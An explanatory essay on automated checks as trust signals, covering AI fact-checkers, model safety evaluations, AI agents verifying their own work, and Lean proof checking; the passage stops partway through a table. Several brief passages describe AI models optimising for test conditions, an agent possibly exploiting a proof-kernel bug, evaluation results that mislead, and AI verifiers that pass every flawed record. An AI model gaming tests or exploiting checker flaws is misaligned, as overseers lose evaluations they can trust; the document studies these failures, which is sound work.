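# Automated verification as a credibility signal: AI fact-checks, safety scores and evaluation badges that do not bind

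## The steps from an automated check to a public claim

In an automated check, software or an AI model examines something and returns a pass, a fail, a score or no usable result. News organisations run such checks on articles, AI developers run them on new models, and companies run them on their own security and privacy practices. Many of these organisations also tell the public that they ran a check, often with a badge, which is a short mark such as "verified" or "fact-checked". The badge gives readers, customers or regulators a reason to trust the product, but how good a reason depends largely on what the organisation does when the check fails, which a badge rarely shows. The question of how organisations respond to failed checks has come up over the Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts and over Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. It applies equally to the safety tests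 that developers run on their most capable models.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) describes AI oversight as resting largely on measurement. Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models on the same test) assess what a model can do, red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) look for ways it fails, and evaluation frameworks certify safety and legal compliance before release. A developer publishes a model card alongside a model to describe its intended uses, behaviour and test results. A compliance certificate is a statement by an auditor or certifying body that an organisation or product met the requirements of a named standard, within a stated scope and at a stated time.

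### Five steps, and a failure at each

News, AI models and compliance look like separate businesses, but a check passes through the same five steps in all of them.

| Step | News article | AI model | Company security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item examined | The draft text | One version of the model | Settings, policies and staff records |
| Check | An AI fact-checker compares statements with sources | A benchmark | Software compares the records with a standard |
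| Verdict | Supported, contradicted, or no source found | A score | Met or not met, for each requirement |
| Decision | Publish, correct or hold | Release, restrict or hold back | Issue or refuse the certificate |
| Public claim | "AI fact-checked" under the headline | The score on the model card | The certificate, or a badge on the company's website |

Suppose a local news site is ready to publish an article about waiting times at a hospital. An AI fact-checker picks out 20 factual statements and compares each with the hospital's published statistics and the site's own archive. It finds support for 17, marks two as contradicted and finds no source for one. The site has a decision rule, which commits it in advance to an action for each possible verdict. If a statement is contradicted, the site holds the article until an editor corrects it. If a statement has no source, it goes back to the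 reporter. The article then appears with "AI fact-checked" under the headline.

The item checked may not be the item that the public claim covers. The fact-checker reads the body of the article, but an editor writes the headline afterwards, and "Waiting times double" is the only part that many people will read. Even if the check worked well on the text, it was too narrow for the claim. Volkswagen's diesel cars are an extreme industrial case. Gasser and colleagues recount that the company's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and altered the car's performance during the test, so the regulator's measurements did not reflect how the car performed on the road. They warn that AI models can come to optimise for test conditions without anyone instructing them to. Items also change after a check, or meet conditions that the check did not include. Gasser and colleagues cite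 a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology which found monitoring after release far less developed than testing before it.

Next, the check itself may be inaccurate. If the archive holds last year's statistics, the fact-checker will support an outdated figure and contradict a correct one. Supporting the outdated figure lets a false statement through, while contradicting the correct one takes up an editor's time. A reader who sees only the badge cares mostly about false statements getting through, and so about pass reliability, the probability that something that passed the check is sound.

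A correct verdict can still reach the public in a misleading form. The site might announce "17 statements verified" and leave out the other three. It might reword a doubtful sentence and rerun the check until the software stops flagging it, then report only the last run. Or it might publish a score of 85 per cent, which is accurate but hides that one of the two contradicted statements is the article's main finding. Gasser and colleagues criticise single scores for AI models for the same reason. A model may improve sharply on one dimension, such as robustness, while getting worse on another, and a combined score hides the trade-off and encourages overconfidence.

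Someone then has to act on the result. The fact-checker sends its two objections to a dashboard that no one has open at six in the evening, and the article goes out on schedule. Product documents will not usually reveal this kind of failure. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, examined two promising systems that ran into obstacles over approvals, data access, staffing and fit with existing work, none of which an evaluation of the model alone would have shown. It notes that model cards describe how a model behaves but typically leave out whether a concrete chain of approval exists. Those systems met obstacles before they reached use, while the concern here is products released despite a failure, but in both cases the documents don't show who had the power to say no. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises this problem for the UK AI Security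 Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and that ministers created without legislation. The institute's testing software, Inspect, is open to anyone and would survive a change of policy, but the paper considers this only partial protection because a tool carries no authority to act on what it finds.

In the last step, a reader may take "AI fact-checked" to mean that a person confirmed everything on the page, including the headline and quotations. The scope gap is the difference between what a check examined and what its audience takes the badge to mean. It can arise without anyone lying. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow test setting but that people interpret as evidence of broader safety. For instance, a low rate of harmful answers to single questions may reveal little about long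 conversations, or about a model that can operate other software. The paper adds that benchmark scores can become the de facto justification for deploying a system, in which case the people making that decision are misreading the scores themselves.

Stating the scope of a certificate is a partial remedy. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses proposed licensed bodies that would assess AI systems. It argues that each finding should apply to a defined service or decision process and should not transfer automatically to another workflow, group of users or jurisdiction. A stated scope helps buyers who read it but is much less useful to people who see only the badge.

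Because the steps form a chain, a strong link cannot make up for a weak one. Take 100 factual errors in the site's articles over a year. If 80 of them sit in text that the fact-checker reads, if it flags 90 per cent of those, and if editors act on one flag in three, the process stops 24 errors:

0.8 × 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.24

A perfect fact-checker would raise that to about 27. Editors who acted on every flag would raise it to 72 with the same software. These figures are invented and real ones will vary, but an organisation that reports only its checker's accuracy has reported one of three factors.

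### Binding, advisory and decorative checks

A **binding check** stops the publication, release or certificate when it fails, unless a named person overrides it by deciding on the record to go ahead anyway. On the news site, the publishing system would block the article as long as it contained a contradicted statement, and an editor who thought the software was wrong would have to record that judgment under their own name to publish it.

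An **advisory check** gives its verdict to people who are free to disregard it. The editor receives the list of doubtful statements and decides what to do. A binding check with an override also leaves the final word to a person, but the default and the record differ. If the editor does nothing, a binding check keeps the article from being published, while an advisory check lets it through, and nobody may ever learn that there was a warning.

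A **decorative check** is one that an organisation advertises even though no result would change what the organisation does. For example, a publisher might run fact-checking software on an article and display a badge, but it would have published the article on schedule whatever the result.

An advisory check, honestly described, is not decorative. There are good reasons to leave the decision with people: the hospital may have revised its figures last week, and an editor who knows this should prevail over software that does not. A site that writes "software flags possible errors for our editors, who decide what to change" has made a claim that is true and that a reader can weigh. The same arrangement under the word "verified" suggests a barrier that does not exist. Advisory checks can also decay. If the fact-checker sends thirty alerts a day and most are false alarms, editors will stop opening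 them, and a useful tool becomes decorative without anyone having decided that it should. (A check that everyone ignores and nobody advertises is merely a waste of money.)

The test for any of these arrangements is whether a failed check would have changed anything and whether an outsider could tell. When every article passes, a binding check and a non-binding one produce the same results and the same badges, so a run of passes does not show which kind is in use. An attestation is a signed record that a given check ran on a given item and returned a given result. It can prove that the check ran and what the result was, but not what the organisation would have done if the result had been different.

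Better evidence would be a decision rule that the organisation published before it knew the result, together with a record of past failures, what followed each one, and who signed the overrides. But a short list of failures may mean either that the check is weak or that reporters have started checking their figures earlier because they know an article with an error won't be published.

### Where the idea comes from

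The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many departments, rules and procedures because the outside world expects them, and that these bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. No Smoking signs protect a company from charges of negligence even if no one enforces them. Econometric analyses reassure investors even if no one reads, understands or believes them, and when a plan fails, managers can produce the analyses to show that they acted prudently. An automated check can likewise provide reassurance beforehand and a defence afterwards.

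Meyer and Rowan explained this by what they called decoupling. Real inspection may reveal that the daily work departs from the official structure, and the organisation would then lose its legitimacy. So the structure stays in place, people get the work done informally, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, boards and government departments cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, since doing so is more stable and more certain than inspecting. Meyer and Rowan expected this mainly where output is hard to appraise. They observed that customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit it in law, which is much harder to do with a high school graduate. The safety of an AI model is probably closer to the graduate than to the car, and badges matter more when output is hard to appraise.

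They wrote that the confidence ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent", because people who believe in the structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. The article is theoretical. It offers propositions and suggests how researchers might test them, so it can help explain why decorative checks exist but does not show how common they are.

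*The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (Power, 1997) examines the growth of auditing in Britain and North America, where it had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Reviewing the book in *The System Cannot Fail*, Bruen (2010) summarises Power's argument that audit routines and slavish adherence to performance measures can end up maintaining the credibility of the audit system itself, yet fall short of the learning and improvement that were supposed to justify them. Bruen finds too little empirical support in places and stresses that Power does not reject monitoring outright.

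Power later argued, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), that organisations themselves build the records and control systems that make them auditable. Their staff gradually come to treat those records as the facts of performance, even when they know how much the records leave out. Power also defends auditing against its harsher critics, because a value that nobody records may have no standing inside an organisation. Once a newsroom starts counting its factual errors, for example, its managers can at least ask about accuracy.

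Critics also accused Power of "sampling on the dependent variable", that is, of choosing cases because they showed the effect. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) lists this among three weaknesses of the original thesis. The objection also applies to automated checks. A scandal can expose a check that does not bind, while a binding check that holds back a bad article seldom makes the news, so known cases will tend to overstate how often checks do not bind.

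Safetywashing means presenting work or results as evidence of safety when they are not. Scholl (2022) introduced the term in *Safetywashing*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Scholl modelled it on greenwashing, the practice of making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. As AI alignment (research on making AI systems act as people intend) attracted more money and attention, Scholl expected more people to have an incentive to overstate how much their projects helped safety. Scholl gave the example of a company that trained models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence", but had not spoken to anyone there and acknowledged possibly having missed something. Safetywashed work may still have some value, just as Scholl granted that greenwashing often does some real good, for example when hotel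 signs discourage guests from having their towels washed.

In the top-rated reply, a reader, Dan H, pointed to X-Risk Sheets, a questionnaire for researchers to include in any paper that they claim reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later applied the word in its title to AI safety benchmarks. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a forum post from March 2026, extends the worry to outside testers. It argues that independent evaluation of new models, a flagship project of people who fear catastrophe from AI, has ended up helping the companies that build the models.

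## How much a pass tells you

Pass reliability depends on how often items are sound before anyone checks them, how often the check passes a sound item, and how often it passes an unsound one. A single accuracy figure for a checker leaves out the first of these and blurs the other two. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts them together. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that an item is sound divided by the chance that it isn't, so that a 20 per cent chance becomes odds of 0.25:

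odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

P(pass | sound) is the probability that a sound item passes. The pass ratio is this probability divided by P(pass | unsound), the probability that an unsound item passes. A pass multiplies the odds that an item is sound by the pass ratio, so a ratio of 10 raises the odds tenfold, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

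### Ten AI agents checking their own work

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured all of these quantities for ten AI agents, each a language model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. The tasks were the 89 in TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark with an official grader for each task. One task was to complete a proof that n + m = m + n and compile it. An agent wrote a full proof, got an error when it ran the compiler, rewrote the faulty step and compiled the proof again without errors. The first compilation was an automated check, which the proof failed. This task required compilation, but the standard instructions for all tasks did not tell the models to test their finished work.

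To judge whether such verdicts were right, the researchers had to reconstruct the work as it stood at the moment of the check. They ran each of the ten models under test three times on every task. Three AI models, including one of the ten, read the logs and marked where the agent first had a complete solution, whether it then checked that solution, and what the check returned. The researchers replayed the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader on the result. The replay worked in 2,498 of 2,549 cases.

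| Measure | Average of ten models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| First complete solution was right | 31.93% | 12–49% |
| Agent checked its solution | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Check caught a wrong solution | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Check passed a right solution | 90.25% | 87–93% |
| Solution that passed was right | 51.52% | 30–67% |
| Solution that failed was wrong | 92.65% | 85–99% |
| Agent repaired an error it had detected | 49.36% | 24–76% |

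Of 1,000 first solutions at the average rates, about 320 are right, and 289 of those pass. The other 680 are wrong, but 262 of them also pass. So 289 of the 551 passes, or 52 per cent, are right. Calculating with odds gives the same answer. The starting odds that a solution is right are 0.32/0.68 = 0.47, and right solutions pass 0.90/0.39 = 2.3 times as often as wrong ones, so the odds after a pass are about 1.1, which is a probability of 52 per cent.

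The calculated figure differs slightly from the measured 51.52 per cent, mainly because the published figures are macro-averages. Luo and colleagues calculated each rate for each model and then averaged across models, and a calculation from those averages need not equal the average of the models' individual results.

A solution that was probably wrong before the checks had roughly even odds of being right after it passed. A fail was much stronger evidence, because most first solutions were wrong and the checks seldom failed a right one. This is a problem for badges, because the public usually sees only the passes.

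The starting odds matter as much as the check. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the ten models, caught 70 per cent of its own wrong solutions, while GPT-5.5 caught only 50 per cent. Their pass ratios were about 3.1 and 1.8, so the weaker model had the better check. But only 12 per cent of its first solutions were right, against 49 per cent for GPT-5.5. When Qwen3.5-9B passed its own work, the work was right 30 per cent of the time; for GPT-5.5 the figure was 64 per cent. Anyone choosing between the two on detection rates would have picked the less reliable pass. (The errors that a strong model still makes are probably harder to spot, which may be why it caught fewer.)

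The checks were still worth running. Accuracy rose from 32 per cent at the first complete solution to 57 per cent at the end of the run. Judging by the averages, repairs after a detected error contributed roughly 21 points of that 25-point gain. The same checks would have achieved almost nothing if the agents had ignored the failures. Better checking also seems to be teachable. After three smaller models were trained on a stronger model's checks and repairs of their work, their success rates on the benchmark rose by 10 to 17 percentage points.

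These results are for agents that check their own work on command-line tasks, all running in the same software. A separate fact-checker or safety test could do better or worse. The AI models that read the logs got 77 to 87 per cent of the labels right on 20 runs that people had reviewed by hand. The grader marked solutions as correct or incorrect independently of those models.

### Repeated checks and selective display

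A producer who dislikes a verdict can often run the check again. Suppose the producer can run three independent checks and display a badge if the item passes any of them. At the average rates above, a wrong solution fails all three with probability 0.61³ = 0.23, so it gets the badge 77 per cent of the time. A right solution gets it almost always. The pass ratio drops to 1.3, and a solution with a badge has a 38 per cent chance of being right, compared with 32 per cent for an unchecked one.

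| When the badge appears | Right solutions with badge | Wrong solutions with badge | Pass ratio | Chance of being right, given the badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, and it passes | 90% | 39% | 2.3 | 52% |
| Three checks, and all pass | 74% | 6% | 12.8 | 86% |
| Three checks, and any passes | 99.9% | 77% | 1.3 | 38% |
| Whatever the verdict | 100% | 100% | 1 | 32% |

The last row is a decorative check. The software may be exactly as good as in the first row, and the badge is still worth nothing as evidence. The third row gets closer to it with every extra attempt. If *a* is the chance that a sound item passes once, *b* the chance that an unsound one does, and the producer may try *k* times, the ratio is

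(1 − (1 − a)^k) / (1 − (1 − b)^k)

which falls towards 1 as *k* grows. AI developers have done something similar by testing several private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishing the best score. Requiring all three passes makes the badge far more reliable, but it also refuses 26 per cent of the right solutions, which is a real cost to the people who produced them.

Both rows with three checks are calculated as if the checks make their mistakes independently, which AI checkers generally don't. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) works out that when an item must pass a chain of checks, each independent check would add the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, but checks that share blind spots add less and less. The paper cites research on 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5 per cent of their own errors when checking themselves, although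 they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

Panels of different AI judges have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimated that their ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and found that errors were even more closely correlated among accurate judges from leading developers. The 86 per cent chance after three passes is therefore a best case.

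Correlation between reruns has the opposite effect when a producer is hunting for a pass. If every rerun returns the same verdict as the first, the producer gains nothing by trying again, and the ratio stays at 2.3. Real reruns usually fall somewhere between the two extremes, and a reader who sees only the badge can't tell where.

A majority vote is not always a safe fix either. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that a vote makes passes less reliable whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Real AI judges met that condition on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges. They did not meet it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

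A producer can also change the item instead of rerunning the check, as the news site did when it reworded a sentence until the software stopped flagging it. If each new attempt has the same chance of being right, this does not change pass reliability. Iyengar shows that extra attempts raise the chance of getting an accepted, correct answer, but only up to the pass reliability of a single attempt.

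When tasks vary in difficulty, a pass becomes less reliable as the number of attempts grows. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that false passes became more common as AI models made more attempts at programming tasks. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, and programs that passed on the remaining hard tasks were more likely to be wrong. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 60 per cent of attempts right, and half are hard, with 5 per cent right. At the pass rates above, 53 per cent of the first attempts that pass are right. If the producer retries each task until something passes, every task gets a badge, but only 44 per cent of the results are right.

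### What the checker can see

A check can also reach a ratio of 1 without selective display, by passing everything. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) reports an example from computer networking. In the system it describes, AI agents change router settings, and software then collects observations from the routers into a dossier that should show whether the change worked. An AI verifier reads the dossier and recommends whether to declare the job complete.

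The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered copies of each, with one defect per copy: an outdated snapshot, output from a command that was not on the agreed list, an observation that a later one contradicted, or a monitoring summary presented as raw device output. All the defects were visible in the text. Two AI verifiers, built on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each read every dossier three times without being told which were altered. Both accepted all 6 sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones, and neither changed its answer on any repeat. The pass ratio in this test was therefore 1, and a pass, even when repeated, gave no indication of whether a dossier was sound.

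A simple rule-based checker accepted the same 6 sound dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones. The researchers had written it to detect those four defects, so its perfect score mostly confirms that explicit rules work when someone can specify the fault in advance. It would miss any other kind of defect. The altered dossiers had passed the system's existing rules, which did not cover the four defects, and an AI verifier might have filled that sort of gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rules should enforce known, precisely defined defects and that the AI verifier's benefit remains unproven. The test is small, with six underlying tasks and two verifiers. Even if the 24 altered dossiers counted as independent cases, catching none of them would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 12 per cent.

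Other AI checkers do much better. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, planted faults in the recorded work of an AI personal assistant and paired each of 637 faulty versions with a clean one. A verifier with access to the full record of the assistant's actions was about 5.4 times as likely to pass a clean version as a faulty one. When the same verifier read only the assistant's final response, it caught 51 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 68 per cent of the clean versions. It therefore passed 32 per cent of the clean versions and 49 per cent of the faulty ones, a pass ratio of 0.65, so anyone relying on it should have trusted an item less after a pass.

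The researchers' own system, Sauron, looks up evidence in that record and in the files the assistant left behind, and checks each claim against its source before using it. It caught 97 per cent of the faults with 2 per cent false alarms, for a ratio of about 33. A pass at that ratio would raise a starting chance of 32 per cent to 94 per cent. The faults were artificial and came from work by a single AI agent, so the ratio may be lower in ordinary use. But the comparison suggests an AI check can be highly informative if it examines the work and not just the producer's account of it.

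How a check treats doubtful cases also matters. A check that finds nothing wrong because it could not open a file has returned no usable result, and counting that as a pass inflates the denominator of the pass ratio. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a verifier that runs its own tests and never turns uncertainty into a pass. They tested it on 36 TerminalBench 2.1 tasks where an agent's five recorded attempts included both successes and failures. It ranked a successful attempt first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a verifier that used the same AI model but gave only scores. Ties for first place counted as successes, which may slightly overstate the result.

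### When displaying a badge carries information

Producers also choose whether to seek a badge, and that choice can itself be informative. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied the same problem for job applicants, whose productivity employers cannot observe before hiring them. Education can distinguish good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones need less money, time or effort to get it. If everyone needs the same amount, everyone will get the same education and employers will learn nothing from it.

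In Spence's example, workers in one group are worth 1 to an employer and workers in the other are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. A worker in the first group who gets *y\** ends up with 2 − *y\**, and so will not get it if *y\** is more than 1. A worker in the second group ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, and so will get it if *y\** is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups and confirms employers' belief that workers with *y\** are worth more, although education makes nobody more productive in the example.

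A badge works as a signal only if a pass is harder to get for a producer whose work is unsound. If producers can retry the check as often as they like, then at the average rates for the ten agents, a right solution needs about 1.1 attempts to pass and a wrong one about 2.6. At £1 per attempt, the badge separates the two only if it is worth between £1.10 and £2.60 to its owner. If an automated check costs pennies and the badge brings in customers, both kinds of producer will get one. A low price therefore weakens the badge as a signal, although it helps anyone trying to find errors.

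A binding check restores the disadvantage of producing unsound work. If failing the check holds up publication or a release, producers of unsound work face delays and lost sales far more often than others do. Limiting the number of attempts or publishing every failure would have a similar effect.

Signals can be wasteful even when they work. Suppose Spence's two groups are equal in size. Without education, employers would pay everyone 1.5. With an education threshold of 1.5, the better workers receive 2 but spend 0.75 on education, leaving them 1.25, and the others receive 1, so both groups are worse off. A strict check can likewise cost honest producers more than they gain from the badge, particularly if customers would have trusted them reasonably well anyway.

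Spence assumed that employers eventually learn their workers' productivity and adjust wages. Readers of a fact-checked article seldom get such feedback, so a wrong belief about a badge can last for years. Spence deliberately left reputation out of his model because job applicants enter the market too rarely to build one. But a newspaper publishes every day and may keep its badge honest to protect its reputation, even if cheating would be easy. Where cheating is easy and reputation doesn't deter it, the producers with the most to hide may want the badge most, as happened with some trust certificates for websites.

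### When silence should count as bad news

If a good result is easy to show, perhaps readers can draw conclusions from the absence of one. Suppose AI developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and buyers assume that a developer who publishes nothing has the average score, 50. Developers above 50 then gain by publishing. Those who stay silent now average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked reliably, nobody would need to require disclosure, because buyers would assume that a silent developer had a low score.

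Voluntary disclosure often fails to expose bad results, partly because people are too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The players who withheld information were, on average, accurate about how receivers would act, so they had good reason to stay quiet.

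The argument also assumes that every developer has a result and can publish it at no cost. A silent developer may have run no test, and buyers cannot easily tell that from a bad result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 4 of 13 AI companies tested their models for risks before release and reported the results on release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Companies disclosed less about risks than about capabilities, and the index points to incentives as a reason: capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could increase the company's liability. A buyer who rejected every company that did not do both would have had only those four to choose from.

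A published result may be the best of several. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a company, or any other sender, that commits to one public test and can then run more in private and show only the favourable results. In the paper's example, the audience takes a cautious action if it puts the chance of good quality between one-third and two-thirds, and a bolder one above two-thirds. If the public test leaves the audience at 50 per cent, the company can gain by testing again in private and revealing only good news. The audience may suspect this and discount whatever it sees, which hurts honest companies too. If the public test leaves the audience at 75 per cent, the company gains nothing from further private testing, so the audience has no reason to suspect it.

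The suspicion is reasonable in medicine, where the law requires companies to report clinical trials. Dai and colleagues cite research on 4,209 trials that were due to report results to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only about 41 per cent met the one-year deadline.

This remedy works only if the audience knows how many extra tests the company could have run. If the limit is three, the company can publish three extra results to prove it has hidden nothing, even if those tests were uninformative. If the audience doesn't know the limit, it can't tell whether three published results are all there were or the best three of thirty. If a badge listed the number of attempts allowed and the verdict on each, the audience could work out which row of the earlier table applies.

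## Machine-checked proofs and the claims attached to them

The ten agents that Luo and colleagues tested passed 39 per cent of their own wrong solutions. A proof checker, software that tests every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules of logic, almost never passes a wrong proof. It is probably the most reliable automated check in use, but people can still claim that a proof shows more than the software checked.

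### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians. Taylor uses it mainly for Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

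Suppose someone wants to prove that 7 is prime. They start with a definition:

n is prime if 1 < n and no whole number k with 1 < k < n divides n

Next they write the statement, "7 is prime", and then a proof, which might go through 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and show that none of them divides 7. Lean translates the proof into a chain of elementary steps, called a proof term, and passes it to the kernel, a small program that applies the rules of logic and does little else. The kernel checks whether each step follows and whether the chain ends at exactly the statement given. It accepts or rejects the proof as a whole, and one wrong sign can be enough to get it rejected.

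Lean's check of a proof does not depend on who or what wrote it. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms, and consider it a natural fit for mathematics done with AI.

Kernels can have bugs. AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in discoveries. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner, who develops Lean software, had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Lean's developers now supply several extra kernels, so a false proof would have to pass all of them. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that one of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory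 is consistent. That proof covers con-leche's code but not the software that runs it, so Breitner also produced con-ron, a version in a second programming language. Kernels written by different people in different languages are much less likely to share a bug than AI judges on a panel are to share a blind spot.

Once the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms behind it, even if the proof runs to millions of lines that nobody has read. But the kernel doesn't check the paper's title or abstract, so a person has to judge whether the formal statement matches them.

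### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret that phrase. It is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of Lean:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Anyone could prove in one line that this version is false, and the kernel would accept the proof. They could then announce that they had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem and that Lean had checked the proof. The proof would be correct, but it would not refute the real theorem, which is about positive numbers.

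Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny files that all compile, which means that Lean processes them without reporting an error. One uses no trick, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one labels 1 as prime. Three of the six tricks rely on misleading definitions or types. Every kernel accepts those three, and only someone who reads the definitions will notice them. Another trick bypasses the kernel, and running the kernel separately exposes it.

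The remaining two rely on an extra axiom or an unfinished proof. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. An author could add a fourth that asserts the theorem. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so anyone who runs it can easily catch this.

An expert can usually read the statement easily, as with the Fermat example, but sometimes it takes a lot of work. In November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of a large class of algebraic structures. According to Buzzard, its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

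Buzzard thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem is that the list is complete, so a badly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the statement false. That reasoning is sensible here, but a successful proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made a statement easier to prove.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running column on AI and mathematics, reports that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's work, which also found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Experts were much less satisfied with a May 2026 Meta paper that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks but contained many errors. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but warn that a badly done one would probably do lasting damage. For example, later work could build on definitions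 that nobody has read.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45 per cent of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but Buzzard notes that none of the three withdrawn ones did.

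This is weaker evidence for Lean than it may seem, because the withdrawals all came from a single error, and an error in a randomly chosen paper would have had a 55 per cent chance of being in one without Lean code. A better reason for confidence is that Lean's kernel would have rejected an argument that depended on the wrong sign.

Lean code also doesn't always cover a paper's main result. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard found around 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. So even with a perfect kernel, the code could support the main theorem in at most about 252 of the 290 cases, or about 87 per cent. Quanta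 Magazine puts the share of OpenAI's results with formal proofs at about a third, and such cases may partly explain why that figure is lower than 45 per cent.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised formal versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow, but OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. The project's introductory notes warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an outside catalogue of part of the release, quotes that warning and explains that its "Lean" badge marks families of papers. It lists 73 papers in 40 families under theoretical computer science, so a badge may mark a family of several papers when only one has a formal proof. A reader who skips the explanation could easily assume that Lean had checked them all.

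OpenAI posted papers with and without formal proofs, so Lean was not a binding check on this release. That was reasonable for work it described as being at different stages of verification. If OpenAI had held back everything without Lean code, it would have kept the sign error from the public, but also more than half of the papers.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that Alpöge had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The release contained about 17 million lines of Lean but no readable paper. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

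Eight days earlier, Buzzard's post had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four and certified the proof as correct.

| Question | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Used the definition in Mathlib, which experts had vetted | Yes |
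| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors, and identical exported proofs |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate copy of the statement | Exact match |
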